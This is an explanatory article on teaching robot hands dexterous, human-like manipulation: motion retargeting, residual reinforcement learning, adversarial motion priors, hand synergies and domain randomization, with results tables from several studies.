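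DexMachina removes these overlaps by replaying the motion in the simulator with the object held fixed, so that contact pushes the fingers out. According to Feng and colleagues, the simulator has no information about which direction is correct. A finger that belongs inside the ring of a scissor handle might therefore end up outside it.

REGRIND builds an interaction mesh, a network of lines that connects the hand to the tool. It marks 21 points on the person's hand and 50 on the tool, then joins neighboring points to form a solid block of tetrahedra. It builds a second mesh from the same points on the tool and the corresponding points on the robot hand, then searches for the robot pose that distorts this mesh least relative to the first.

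To measure distortion, it describes each point by its position relative to the average of its neighbors, known as its Laplacian coordinate:

$$L_i = p_i - \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i} p_j$$

Here p is a point's position and N the set of its neighbors. The deformation energy adds up the changes in these coordinates between the human mesh and the robot mesh:

$$D = \sum_i \lVert L_i^{\text{human}} - L_i^{\text{robot}}\rVert$$

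Suppose a person's fingertip has two neighbors, both on a handle, 1 cm and 3 cm below it. Their average is 2 cm below the fingertip, so the fingertip's coordinate is 2 cm upward. If the robot's fingertip is 1 cm too low, its coordinate shrinks to 1 cm, which adds 1 cm to the energy. A fingertip 1 cm too high adds the same amount. Neither error would change the result of the *DexMV* formula if the whole hand had shifted, because the vectors within the hand would stay the same.

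The program adds a smoothness term like the one in *DexMV*. It also treats joint limits, speed limits and the ban on overlapping solids as hard constraints, so it can't accept a small overlap to get a better match elsewhere.

### Correcting the motion without losing it

The retargeted motion still contains no forces, so Feng and colleagues trained a policy to correct it. At each step, the target for the joints is the retargeted pose q̄ plus a scaled correction from the policy π:

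$$q^{\text{target}}_t = \bar q_t + \alpha \odot \pi(\bar q_t, o_t)$$

The observation o includes the positions of the robot's joints and of the tool, and α sets the maximum correction to each joint. Engineers call this residual learning because the policy adds only a correction to the base motion.

The largest term in the reward depends on the average distance ε between points on the tool and their recorded positions. It equals 1.5 × exp(−ε/0.02), with ε in meters, so an average distance of 1 cm earns 61% of the term's maximum and 5 cm earns 8%. Other terms reward matching the tool's speed and, with small weights, the wrist's position and orientation. The reward also discourages large or abrupt corrections.

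Like Adroit's relocate reward, this reward has no term for finger posture. The human grip comes partly from the base motion, since the policy only adds corrections to it. It also comes from starting each training attempt at a random moment of the retargeted motion, with the hand and tool already in the corresponding poses.

### Equal in simulation, unequal on the robot

Feng and colleagues tested REGRIND on two hands, the 16-joint LEAP and the 20-joint WUJI. In the scissors task, the robot had to pick up the scissors, point them in the right direction, and open and close them by at least 20 degrees. In the screwdriver task, it had to rotate the screwdriver at least one full turn while holding it upright. The table compares REGRIND with a DexMachina-style method. The hardware columns give successes in ten attempts.

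| Task | REGRIND, simulation | REGRIND, hardware | DexMachina-style, simulation | DexMachina-style, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, scissors | 99.8% | 9 | 22.3% | 0 |
| LEAP, screwdriver | 99.7% | 10 | 99.7% | 2 |
| WUJI, screwdriver | 98.8% | 9 | 99.3% | 5 |
| WUJI, scissors | 98.7% | 0 | 0% | Not run |

The LEAP screwdriver result is the most interesting one. Both policies succeeded in 99.7% of simulated attempts, and both kept the tool within a centimeter of its recorded path on average. On the real hand, one succeeded every time and the other twice. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand comparisons. (The gap on the WUJI screwdriver is less certain, because chance would produce one at least that wide about one time in seven.)

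Feng and colleagues suggest that the DexMachina-style policies learned to exploit artifacts of the simulator, which are behaviors its approximate physics allows but the real world does not. On the robot, these policies held the screwdriver in unstable grips and moved so aggressively that they overshot or hit the table. The researchers think retargeting with the interaction mesh prevented this by keeping the policy close to a sound grip.

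They call this a hypothesis and did not test it. A grip can also fail on a real robot without exploiting anything, just because it leaves little room for error. Their explanation does have some support, since the simulator varied the tool's friction by up to 50% either way during training, along with motor strength and sensor delay. A merely delicate grip would probably have failed in some of those conditions too. Running both policies in a second simulator with a different contact model would be one way to test the explanation.

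The comparison uses the researchers' own version of DexMachina, which retargets motion and removes overlaps as the original does but then trains in the same way as REGRIND. It is a poor test of DexMachina as a whole because it does not test the virtual springs or the rewards for motion and contact that DexMachina's designers considered essential. It is still a good test of retargeting, since the base motions differed while the training was the same.

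No method worked on the WUJI scissors. The others failed in simulation, and REGRIND's success rate fell from 98.7% in simulation to zero on the robot. Feng and colleagues attribute this to an inaccurate 3D model of the scissors and to the hand's motors, which outside forces cannot turn. A finger with such motors does not yield when it presses on something in slightly the wrong place. Evidently, a policy that keeps the human grip can still fail when the simulator models the hand or the tool inaccurately.

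The setup also made the hardware tests easier. A motion capture system gave the policy the tool's exact position, and the LEAP hand used oversized 3D-printed tools because it is too big for ordinary ones. Feng and colleagues describe REGRIND's motion as fluid and human-like, but they measured only success and the error in the tool's position.

### Searching for commands that work

Feng and colleagues also tested SPIDER, a method that trains no policy, and it failed every attempt at all four tasks in simulation. *SPIDER* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results on other tasks.

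SPIDER starts with a rough sequence of commands U from ordinary retargeting. It creates many variations by adding random changes W, runs each one in a simulator, and calculates a cost J for how far the robot and the object stray from the recording and how much effort the commands take. It then moves the commands toward the variations that did well:

$$U \leftarrow U + \frac{\sum_j e^{-J_j/\lambda}\,W_j}{\sum_j e^{-J_j/\lambda}}$$

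A variation with a low cost gets a large weight, and λ controls how much the lowest-cost variations outweigh the others. The random changes are large at first, to find a grip that works, and then shrink to refine it.

A search like this can find a grip that works but differs from the person's. Pan and colleagues therefore added an optional virtual force that pulls the object toward the intended points of contact and fades as the search continues. On one set of recordings, this guidance raised SPIDER's score for keeping the object on its path from 49 to 57 out of 100. Plain retargeting scored 11.

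The result can also serve as a base for reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues trained a simulated hand to grasp a cup, using a motion they had reconstructed from video. In the plain retargeted version, the cup drifted out of the hand because the camera lost sight of part of the scene. Over seven training runs, policies that followed this version completed 7% of the task on average, compared with 99% for policies that followed the version SPIDER corrected.

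This seems to conflict with SPIDER's scores of zero in the REGRIND tests. Feng and colleagues used SPIDER's official code and tried many settings, so careless testing is unlikely to explain the zeros. The difference in tasks may matter more, since a cup can be held in many ways but scissors require fingers inside two rings. The tests also compared SPIDER's fixed sequence of commands with policies that could react when the tool slipped.

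A real Allegro hand following SPIDER's commands turned a light bulb, picked up a spoon, unplugged a charger and played a guitar. Pan and colleagues show these runs but don't give success rates. The hand replays its commands without checking where the object is, so it fails if the object starts far from its expected position.

### When the recorded motion can't be trusted

REGRIND and DexMachina worked from careful recordings, but *DexMan* (Hsieh, Tu and colleagues, 2025) started from a single ordinary video, with no depth measurements or information about the camera. Its program has to estimate the shape and size of each object as well as the motion, so the reconstructed hand may not touch the object at all.

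This creates a dilemma for any reward that pays for imitation. If the robot has to follow the estimated motion closely, it copies the mistakes and fails to grasp anything. If the reward is looser, the robot may learn to avoid touching the object, because clumsy contact knocks the object off its path and lowers the score. (The hand that Huang and colleagues penalized for impacts also learned to touch nothing.)

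Hsieh and colleagues reward the contact itself. Their program finds the spots on the object that the person's fingers came close to and pays the robot for bringing the same fingers to the same spots. For one fingertip, and leaving out a bonus for lifting the object, the reward is:

$$w\,\bigl(1 + \gamma\,\langle n, d\rangle\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda\lVert p - v\rVert^2}$$

Here p is the robot's fingertip, v is the spot on the object, n is the direction the finger's pad faces, and d is the direction from the fingertip to the spot. The dot product of n and d is 1 when the pad faces the spot and −1 when the back of the finger does. With γ at 0.5, touching with the pad would give three times the reward of touching with the back. The spots move with the object, so the reward still applies if the object is not exactly at the position inferred from the video.

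A simulated humanoid with two Shadow hands learned from each of 100 videos of two-handed tasks. Fifty were real, and the AI video model Veo 3 generated the other 50.

| Reward | Success, real videos | Success, generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 27.4% | 39.0% |
| Without the reward for tracking the object | 18.4% | 34.6% |
| Without the contact reward | 7.2% | 7.8% |

(The paper's introduction gives 37.0% for the generated videos.) With motion this noisy, the contact reward, for touching the object in the right place, mattered more than the task reward, for moving the object to where it should go.

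Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their system puts completing the task ahead of natural motion and that, even with the contact reward, the robot's movements deviate from the human ones. In one failure, the robot began to lift a guitar correctly but could not hold it as the demonstrator had, because its arms were too short. They tested the system only in simulation.

### Results on physical hands

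Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous Robot Manipulation from Human Demonstrations via Contact-Anchored Retargeting*, also treat contact as the part of a demonstration worth keeping, but they use it to guide retargeting. They recorded people with 22 motion capture cameras, which track motion far more accurately than video does. A simulated human hand then repeated each recorded motion, with small corrections from a policy, so that the simulator could supply the contacts and forces missing from the recording. Finally, they searched for robot poses that put the same parts of the fingers on the same spots on the object.

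This method was compared with other retargeting methods on 100 motions. Jitter here measures unsteadiness in joint speed, and a violation is a joint angle outside the robot's range.

| Retargeting method | Distance from contact points | Joint-limit violations | Jitter (radians per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching vectors within the hand | 10.6 mm | 29.9% | 3.46 |
| Matching positions | 15.7 mm | 10.9% | 1.63 |
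| SPIDER, default settings | 49.9 mm | 3.3% | 0.73 |
| Matching contacts | 14.7 mm | 3.2% | 0.53 |

Matching vectors, *DexMV*'s approach, brought the fingers closest to the right spots even though it ignores the object. But it often produced joint angles that the real hand cannot reach, and its motion had more than six times the jitter of the contact method's. The contact method took 8,513 seconds for the whole set, while matching positions took 22 seconds.

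On two physical arms with five-fingered hands, the policies stacked paper cups in seven of ten attempts, passed a bottle from hand to hand and stood it up in five, poured water in six, and flipped a bottle within the hand in three. The policies had no training on hardware. Yang and colleagues did not test another method on the same robots, so these results show that the approach can work but not how much the contact matching contributed.

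According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a system called AINA learned nine everyday tasks for a multi-fingered hand from recordings made with camera glasses, without robot data, simulation or reinforcement learning.

*Video2Sim2Real* reports the highest success on hardware among these systems and also measures how the robot moved. A LEAP hand on a robot arm learned seven tasks, including placing fruit, seasoning a steak and handing over a tissue box, each from a single video taken with a depth camera. It succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts.

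The method identifies the moments when the hand first moves the object, brings it to its destination and lets it go. For each moment, it recalculates the robot's pose from the object's shape and position. It then blends these poses into the motion retargeted from the human, using the same polynomial that describes a minimum-jerk reach.

In simulation, the researchers compared this with five ways of using the retargeted motion in reinforcement learning. The versions shown here also had shaped rewards for approaching, touching and lifting the object. An attempt counted as safe if it stayed consistent with the demonstrated behavior and avoided unwanted collisions.

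| Use of the retargeted motion | Success | Safe | Arm jerk | Hand jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy adds corrections to it | 52.9% | 29.0% | 58.6 | 55.4 |
| Reward for staying close to it | 24.3% | 56.7% | 29.8 | 63.8 |
| Only as a starting pose | 19.5% | 14.3% | 169.0 | 42.0 |
| Only as a starting pose, recalculated | 14.3% | 16.7% | 1,300.6 | 28.6 |
| None | 15.7% | 17.6% | 523.0 | 19.4 |
| *Video2Sim2Real* | 91.4% | 100% | 3.7 | 5.7 |

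The arm's jerk was about nine times as high when the policy had no human motion to follow as when it corrected the retargeted motion. The fingers, however, moved more smoothly without the human motion, perhaps because finger positions estimated from video are themselves jittery. Results varied enormously between tasks, so the exact ratios are unreliable. The jerk of *Video2Sim2Real* is low partly because the method blends and smooths its paths.

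The robot's arm largely follows the path of the person's, but its grip may differ. For tasks that involve grasping, a separate program generates possible grips near where the person held the object, then tests them in simulation by lifting and shaking the object. The robot's fingers use a grip that passed this test.

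## How do learned models of human hand movement steer training?

A retargeted clip shows a robot one way to do a task, with one object in one place. *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking* (2026) points out that a policy that tracks the clip moves like a person but cannot depart from the recorded motion. A policy trained only to reach goals copes with new positions, but it settles on unnatural and unreliable finger strategies. The paper therefore trains one policy in two sets of simulated environments at once. One set rewards the hand for following the recorded motion. The other varies the starting states and goals, and gives a sparse reward for getting the object to its goal.

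Researchers can also fit a model, called a motion prior, to recordings of people. This model captures what human movements have in common, so the policy does not have to follow any single clip. The prior can score the policy's motion as part of the reward, limit the commands the policy can give, or shape the random variations the hand tries during training.

### A reward for resembling the recordings

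Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, introduced adversarial motion priors to make animated characters move realistically. Their reward has two parts:

$$r_t = w^G r^G_t + w^S r^S_t$$

The task reward, marked G, covers what the character should achieve, and an engineer writes it by hand. The style reward, marked S, covers how the character should move, and it comes from a neural network called a discriminator. This network receives two consecutive states of the body, s and s′, and outputs a number D. It trains to output 1 for pairs from the recordings M and −1 for pairs from the policy's own practice:

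$$\min_D\;\mathbb{E}_{M}\left[(D(s,s')-1)^2\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[(D(s,s')+1)^2\right]$$

The output then determines the style reward:

$$r^S_t=\max\left[0,\;1-0.25\,(D(s_t,s_{t+1})-1)^2\right]$$

Suppose two hands carry the ball equally well under Adroit's relocate reward, but D is 0.8 for the hand with curled fingers and −0.8 for the hand with a flapping middle finger. Their style rewards are then 0.99 and 0.19. If an engineer added the style reward to the relocate reward with a weight of 1, the first hand would earn 0.8 points more per step than the second, or 160 more over a 200-step episode. But the second hand could make up the difference by getting the ball to the target about five steps sooner, so the engineer still has to choose the weights carefully. Peng and colleagues gave their two rewards equal weight.

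Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. As the policy's motion gets closer to the recordings, the discriminator has to find subtler differences. If no difference remained, its best output would be 0 for every pair, and the style reward would be 0.75 at every step. Such training is often unstable, and Peng and colleagues found that the most important remedy was a penalty that keeps D from changing steeply around the recorded data.

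The recordings don't need to include commands, and the character's motion doesn't have to be matched to a particular clip frame by frame. But the recordings need to cover the movements the task requires. A simulated humanoid trained to match a target speed achieved 90% of the maximum task return when its style reward came from 56 clips of walking, jogging and running. With walking clips alone, it achieved 46% because it never ran.

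A learned style reward can also be underspecified, so a policy can collect it without doing what the recordings show. One character shuffled forward instead of learning a front flip. Another held a fixed pose on the ground instead of rolling, because the researchers had left joint and body velocities out of the discriminator's input. Peng and colleagues measured the distance from the recorded poses for characters that imitated a single clip, and used pictures and video to show the style of characters that also had a task.

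Such a prior can replace many hand-written reward terms. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to walk at a commanded speed. With the task reward alone, the simulated robot kept to the speed by vibrating its legs violently, which the researchers judged too dangerous for the real robot. They compared a standard reward with 13 hand-written style terms against a style reward learned from 4.5 seconds of a German shepherd's motion. Energy use, measured as power divided by the product of weight and speed, was 5.2 to 14.0 with the task reward alone, 1.4 to 1.5 with the hand-written terms and 0.9 to 1.1 with the learned reward. The researchers showed that the gait looked natural but, unlike efficiency, did not measure this. The method is still used for four-legged robots. *PALo* (2025)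 adds that overly complex rewards can cause unnatural motion by creating loopholes.

### Adversarial rewards for hands and tools

Garcia-Hernando, Johns and Kim had already applied an adversarial reward to the Adroit hand in *Physics-Based Dexterous Manipulations with Estimated Hand Poses and Residual Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to let people handle virtual objects with bare hands in front of a depth camera. The camera's estimate of the hand is slightly wrong, so the virtual fingers miss the object. A policy therefore corrects each joint's command by up to 20% of the action space. Its reward combines task progress with the score of a discriminator trained on the 2017 Adroit demonstrations.

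This discriminator receives the state of the task and the command, whereas Peng and colleagues' network received only the motion of the body. The difference matters for the hammer held by its head, because a network needs the hammer's position as well as the finger positions to distinguish this grip from the same grip on the handle.

In a first experiment, the researchers added random errors of about 3 degrees to recorded demonstrations and used the altered demonstrations as the person's input. The table gives success rates on demonstrations that the policy had not trained on.

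| Method | Door | Hammer | Pen | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input without correction | 74% | 56% | 70% | 83% |
| Task reward, no human input | 59% | 44% | 38% | 0% |
| Task and adversarial rewards, no correction limit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Task and adversarial rewards, limited correction | 83% | 58% | 87% | 17% |

The adversarial reward in the third row can hurt training. A policy that produced whole commands failed at every task when it trained on both the task reward and the adversarial reward, although the task reward alone had taught the hand three of them. The adversarial reward worked only when the policy made small corrections to motion that was already nearly right, and even then the corrections ruined performance on the ball task. Garcia-Hernando and colleagues suspect the cause was their reinforcement learning algorithm, which had also failed on that task without human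 input.

The evidence for natural motion is a pair of image sequences and a video. In them, the policy trained on both rewards resembles the human demonstrations more closely than one trained on the task reward alone and given the same human input. The researchers did not measure this resemblance, and much of it comes from the person's own movement, since the policy can change each command only a little. The 2017 pen demonstrations also came from a trained policy, so on that task the discriminator presumably learned to recognize that policy's style of movement rather than a person's.

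*Manipulate as Human* (Ma, Tian and Gao, 2025) measured the resemblance to human movement, though with a robot arm and a simple gripper that already held a hammer. People swing a hammer back before they strike, which stores energy for the blow. A robot trained only to hit the nail moves the hammer close to the nail and strikes from there.

Ma and colleagues filmed two people hammering and kept five clips, each less than a second long. Their program located the hip, elbow, wrist and hand in each frame and matched them to joints of the robot arm. The task reward had a weight of 0.6 and covered the force on the nail and the distance between hammer and nail. The style reward had a weight of 0.4, and its discriminator received the orientations of the arm's joints and the tool. The table gives averages over ten simulated trials.

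| Measure | With style reward | Without style reward | Planned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse on the nail | 4,238 | 2,507 | 2,351 |
| Impulse per unit of energy | 1.56 | 1.26 | 1.34 |
| Distance from the human path | 0.29 | 1.36 | 0.88 |

Impulse is force added up over time. The paper gives it in kilogram-meters per second, but 4,238 kilogram-meters per second would be the momentum of a small car at running pace, so only the ratios are useful. The last row is the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that could connect two people from start to finish if each walked one of the paths without turning back.

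The stronger blow is interesting because the task reward stops growing once the force on the nail reaches a set level, so the extra impulse was probably a by-product of the human backswing. The distance from the human path is less surprising, since the style reward encouraged the robot to hammer like a human. That distance also covers only the movement of the end of the arm, and no viewers rated the motion. For the physical arm, Ma and colleagues show photographs of a successful blow but give no measurements.

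### Reducing many joints to a few numbers

A prior can also act on the commands themselves. People rarely move one finger joint at a time. When they reach for a cup, all four fingers bend together. Researchers call such a coordinated pattern a hand synergy. *Neural bases of hand synergies* traces the first description of these patterns in grasping to an experiment in which people shaped their hands around imagined objects. Because no object was there to push the fingers into place, the hand shapes showed how people plan a grasp.

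The usual way to find the patterns is principal component analysis. It starts from a large table of recorded joint angles and finds the single pattern that accounts for as much of their variation as possible, then the pattern that accounts for most of the remainder, and so on. Any posture q is then approximately the average posture plus some amount z of each pattern e:

$$q \approx \bar q + z_1 e_1 + z_2 e_2 + \dots + z_k e_k$$

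Each pattern is a list with one number per joint. In a study of ten people, *Learning Grasp Configuration Through Object-Specific Hand Primitives for Posture Planning* found that four patterns explained 87% of the variation. The first bends all four fingers, the little finger most. The second bends the knuckles while straightening the middle joints of the fingers, or the reverse. The third moves the index finger toward the object and the other fingers away from it. The fourth draws the thumb and fingers together.

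The share of variation that a few patterns explain depends on the people, the objects and the joints. *Quantitative Investigation of Hand Grasp Functionality* reports that two patterns explained 79% of the variation and four explained 93%, but in an earlier analysis by the same group, which pooled everyone's data, two explained less than 65%. *Analysis of Hand and Wrist Postural Synergies in Tolerance Grasping* found that it took four patterns to explain over 80% of the variation in 15 hand joints, and six when the wrist was included. Robot hands show a similar regularity. *Replicating Human Hand Synergies Onto Robotic Hands* describes a database of grasps from years of work with the DLR Hand II, 74% of which could be represented by two numbers instead of 12 joint angles.

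Roboticists call these patterns eigengrasps when they use them to control a hand. The policy outputs the amounts z, and the formula converts them to joint angles. The first two human patterns both move the middle finger together with its neighbors, so a hand limited to those two can't raise that finger alone, and no reward term is needed to prevent the gesture.

The patterns left out may still matter. A fingertip adjustment of a few millimeters adds little to the variation in a set of recordings, but it can determine whether a hand holds a screwdriver or drops it.

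### Learning on a real hand with two numbers

*LAMP* applies this idea to a physical six-joint hand mounted on a robot arm. Its prior is a pair of neural networks that reduce the six joint commands to two numbers, the coordinates of a latent space. Unlike principal component analysis, the networks can represent curved relationships between joints. They also take account of what the hand has just done.

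An encoder reads the last eight hand commands and outputs a center μ, a point in the latent space that fits the current phase of the movement. A decoder D turns any point in that space into six joint commands. The two networks train on demonstrations until the decoder can predict the next recorded command, and the researchers then freeze them. During the task, the hand receives the command:

$$h_{t+1} = D(\mu_t + \Delta z_t + s\,\rho_t)$$

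The offset Δz comes from a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations using camera images. The correction ρ comes from reinforcement learning on the real robot, and s limits its size. For example, if the fingers have been closing around a bottle, μ represents closing them a little further. The offset adapts this motion to the bottle in view, and the correction makes small changes that led to success on the robot.

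People wearing a glove recorded 20 to 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks: placing a bottle in a narrow box, opening a drawer by a small handle, pulling out a tissue and assembling a box. The table gives the average success rate over the four tasks, with 20 attempts at each.

| Hand commands | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two latent numbers, with recent history | 56% | 99% |
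| Two latent numbers, without history | 40% | 74% |
| Larger latent space, with history | 31% | 55% |
| Six joint commands | 5% | 4% |

The gap between the first and last rows is far too wide to be due to chance. Random changes to six separate joints usually broke the hand's contact with the object, so there were few successes to learn from. The researchers also tried controlling the hand with two numbers from principal component analysis. This made imitation much better than direct joint commands did, but random corrections could still break contact.

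The researchers used the same camera-image classifier to assign the robot's reward and to determine whether test attempts had succeeded, so a policy that had learned to fool the classifier would have scored well on both.

To assess how natural the motion was, the researchers measured jitter in the commands, which was lowest with their method, and how far small random changes moved the hand from the demonstrated postures. Neither measure shows whether an observer would find the finished motion human-like. The prior also needs new demonstrations for each task, and reducing six joints to two numbers is easier than doing the same for a hand with more than 20 joints.

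Limiting a policy's actions does not guarantee natural motion either. Peng and colleagues compared their style reward with a latent space for animated characters. Both produced far more lifelike motion than training without recordings. Characters learned new tasks faster with the latent space, but it first needed long training of its own. The policy also sometimes chose latent points that had not come up in that training, which produced unnatural motion.

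### Changing only the random variations

When a policy outputs how much of each human movement pattern to use, its random variations also follow those patterns, so a small change to one number bends all the fingers together. It was therefore unclear whether earlier methods had worked because they restricted the hand's commands or because they led the policy to try better movements.

Gupta, Lum and colleagues (2026), in *EigenDEXplore*, separated the two. They took hand postures from a large collection of first-person video, retargeted them to each robot hand, and kept enough patterns to explain 90% of the variation. This took nine patterns for the 22-joint Sharpa hand and six for the 12-joint XHand. Their method leaves the policy in charge of every joint and uses the patterns only in the noise:

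$$q^{*} = a + \sigma_q\odot\eta_q + E^{T}(\sigma_e\odot\eta_e)$$

Here a is the policy's command for each joint, the η terms are random draws from a normal distribution, and the σ terms set their size. The matrix E contains the human patterns, one per row. The first noise term moves each joint independently, and the second moves joints together, as human joints tend to move. Training starts with the same total noise as ordinary training, half from each term.

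Suppose a hand can grasp a tool only if four fingers close together. If each finger independently opens or closes at random, all four close one time in 16, but if a single random number controls them all, they close one time in two. The hand will therefore reach a grasp by chance much sooner, and reinforcement learning can start to improve it.

The researchers compared four schemes, shown here for the Sharpa hand.

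| Scheme | Numbers the policy outputs | Random variation |
|---|---|---|
| Joint commands | 22 | Each joint separately |
| Human patterns only | 9 | Along the patterns |
| Joints plus patterns | 31 | Both |
| EigenDEXplore | 22 | Both |

The researchers first trained the Sharpa hand to move tools through a series of target positions, using the setup from *SimToolReal*. Averaged over five training runs, EigenDEXplore reached 10.6 targets in a row and joint commands reached 7.9. They then continued one run per scheme with stricter targets. EigenDEXplore ended at 14.1, joints plus patterns at 12.0 and joint commands at 4.9. The scheme limited to human patterns had beaten joint commands on the easy targets but lost that advantage when the targets required finer movements.

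The restriction did more harm when an Allegro hand had to turn a large cube. With the human patterns, the hand had only ten directions of movement for its 16 joints, and it performed poorly, probably because people rarely hold their fingers in the positions this task needs. EigenDEXplore reached 12.3 targets in a row, compared with 8.8 for joint commands.

These results seem to conflict with those of *LAMP*, where a tight restriction helped greatly. Differences in the prior and the amount of practice may explain this. *LAMP* fitted its two numbers to demonstrations of the same task, so they covered the movements that the task required, and its robot had only 20,000 to 40,000 steps to learn. Gupta and colleagues used general human postures and billions of simulated steps. Ruling out most movements probably helps when practice is scarce, but with enough practice a policy can find useful movements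 outside the human range, which a restriction keeps it from using.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether any correlated noise would work. They used SPIDER, which improves a sequence of commands by trying variations, and replaced the human patterns with random ones of the same strength. The random patterns did worse than independent noise, while the human patterns did as well or better. The benefit therefore depends on which joints move together. Noise limited to the few strongest human patterns also did worse than independent noise in SPIDER, so exploration can be too narrow.

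Human patterns help most when training offers little other guidance. When the reward in DexMachina's box task covered only the object, they raised the Allegro hand's score for keeping the object on its path from 0.46 to 0.80. With DexMachina's virtual springs and its rewards for human motion and contact, the two kinds of noise gave similar results in most cases. Results for the Inspire hand, which has only six driven joints to coordinate, changed little throughout.

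### The grips these policies learned

Gupta and colleagues ran two of the *SimToolReal* policies on a physical Sharpa hand in tasks such as hammering and brushing. On average, the policy trained with human patterns completed 82% of each movement, compared with 33% for the one trained with independent noise.

The hand trained with independent noise usually gripped the tool between the pad of its middle finger and the backs of the two neighboring fingers. The tool tended to slip because the backs of the fingers have little friction. The other hand held the tool with the pads of its thumb, index and middle fingers, and rested it against the side of the ring finger.

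Both policies had trained on the same reward and could give the same commands. EigenDEXplore discards its patterns after training, so nothing in the finished system constrains the hand to a human grip. The grip must come from what the hand tried while it was learning. This agrees with the earlier finding that a policy cloned from demonstrations keeps its human style after the demonstrations' influence has faded.

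But the comparison involves only one trained policy of each kind, and another run with independent noise might have found a better grip. Gupta and colleagues also gave the hand's sideways finger joints their full range, which the original *SimToolReal* had narrowed. Keeping the narrower range might have prevented some of the odd grips. They described the grips and showed pictures of them but did not measure how human-like the grips were.

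On a physical Allegro hand, the policies trained to turn a cube averaged 11.9 targets in a row with human patterns and 8.5 without, over 40 trials each. The trials varied widely, with the longest reaching 41 and 32 targets respectively, so this gap could be due to chance.

### Imitating the fingers before learning to grasp

A prior can also supply the motion that a policy starts from. Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Affordance-Aware Robotic Dexterous Grasping with Human-like Priors*, trained a simulated Shadow hand in two stages. First, a policy learned to follow about 2,200 recorded movements of human right hands. Its main reward compares F points on the robot's hand with the same points on the human hand:

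$$r_{\text{finger}} = \sum_{f=1}^{F} w_f\, e^{-\lambda_f \lVert j^{\,\text{robot}}_f - j^{\,\text{human}}_f\rVert^2}$$

Here j is the position of a point, w is its weight, and λ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. A second term penalizes wasted power.

The researchers then froze this policy and trained another to add corrections to its commands, so that the hand could grasp particular objects. This second stage rewarded reaching the object and moving it to its goal, and penalized touching parts that a person would avoid, such as the blade of a knife. The AI model GPT-4V described these parts from pictures of the object, and other programs marked the matching regions. Finally, the researchers trained a policy to imitate the combined policy using only information that a real robot would have.

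Unlike the other work on hands described here, this study scored each motion for human-likeness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another AI model, rated sequences of images from each grasp. The table shows how each part of the method affected results on familiar objects when the policy knew the object's exact position.

| Training | Success | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 85.4% | 5.2 |
| Imitation of human fingers | 87.9% | 8.2 |
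| Imitation and penalty for the wrong parts | 89.2% | 8.6 |

(The paper's text says that human-likeness rises sharply without the imitation stage, but the figures show the opposite, and the rest of the paper supports them.) Imitation had a similar effect on UniDexGrasp++, an existing grasping method, whose score rose from 5.4 to 7.8 while its success hardly changed.

No people rated the grasps, so it is uncertain how well the score matches human opinion. It also seems to measure more than finger motion. For policies that worked from camera data, the penalty for touching the wrong parts raised the score from 5.6 to 7.2 without any imitation of human fingers. Gemini apparently gave higher scores for picking up a knife by the handle, however the fingers moved.

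## Is the human way of moving best for a robot hand?

People pick up a kitchen knife by the handle partly because the blade would cut them. A metal hand has no skin to cut, but it still needs to hold the handle to slice bread. A reward for human-like motion encourages both the human habits that suit the task and those that suit only the human body.

Robot hands have learned to turn blocks and move tools without any recordings of human fingers, so a robot hand can become skilled without them. Human grips are most useful for tools, because tools are designed for human hands. Even then, a robot may need to copy only where a person touches the tool, not how their fingers move.

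### Human grasps without human examples

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a five-fingered Shadow hand at OpenAI to turn a block on its palm. Each time the block reached its target orientation, the program set a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took too long over one target or completed 50 turns. The hand learned entirely in simulation, without demonstrations, from this reward:

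$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1} + 5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{target reached}] - 20\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{block dropped}]$$

Here d is the angle in radians between the block and its target, and the hand reaches a target when the angle falls below 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). A 90-degree turn earns about 1.2 points for the rotation and 5 for reaching the target, so one drop loses more points than three such turns earn. The reward has no term for the hand itself.

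Andrychowicz and colleagues saw the hand use many human grasps, even though their reward, like the one for Adroit's pen task, describes only the object and so could have led to strange grips. They matched six of the grasps to a standard classification, including a pinch between two fingertips, a three-finger grip and a grasp with the whole hand. The hand also learned finger gaiting, in which some fingers hold the object while others let go and reposition. On the physical hand, the policy completed a median of 13 turns in a row over ten trials, and its best trial reached the limit of 50.

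People usually rely on the index or middle finger for precise grips, but this Shadow hand tended to use its little finger. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that this is because that finger has one more joint than the index, middle and ring fingers. They did not test whether the little finger worked better, but the explanation is plausible. Human demonstrations would probably have trained the hand to rely on a less mobile finger.

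This is good evidence that human-like grasps can emerge from practice alone. It is weaker evidence about how human the motion looked overall, since the researchers show pictures and a video but don't report how often each grasp occurred. The hand's human shape also makes some human grasps likely, whatever the training method. The policy was also less able than Adroit's to make wild movements, because each command set a joint's target relative to its current angle and the software smoothed abrupt changes.

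### What varied physics can rule out

The researchers also changed the simulator's physics from one episode to the next. They drew friction from 70% to 130% of its calibrated value, and the masses of the block and the hand's parts from 50% to 150%. They also varied the size of the block, the strength of the motors and even gravity. Training then maximizes the average return over all these versions of the world:

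$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t \;\Big|\; \pi, \mu\right]$$

The symbol μ stands for one set of physical properties. Suppose a delicate grip holds the block only when friction is at least 95% of its calibrated value. In a simulator with fixed friction, the grip always works and earns the full 6.2 points for a 90-degree turn. With varied friction, it drops the block in about 42% of attempts and loses 4.7 points on average. A firmer grip that still holds at 70% of the calibrated value earns 6.2 points in both cases, so training with varied friction favors it.

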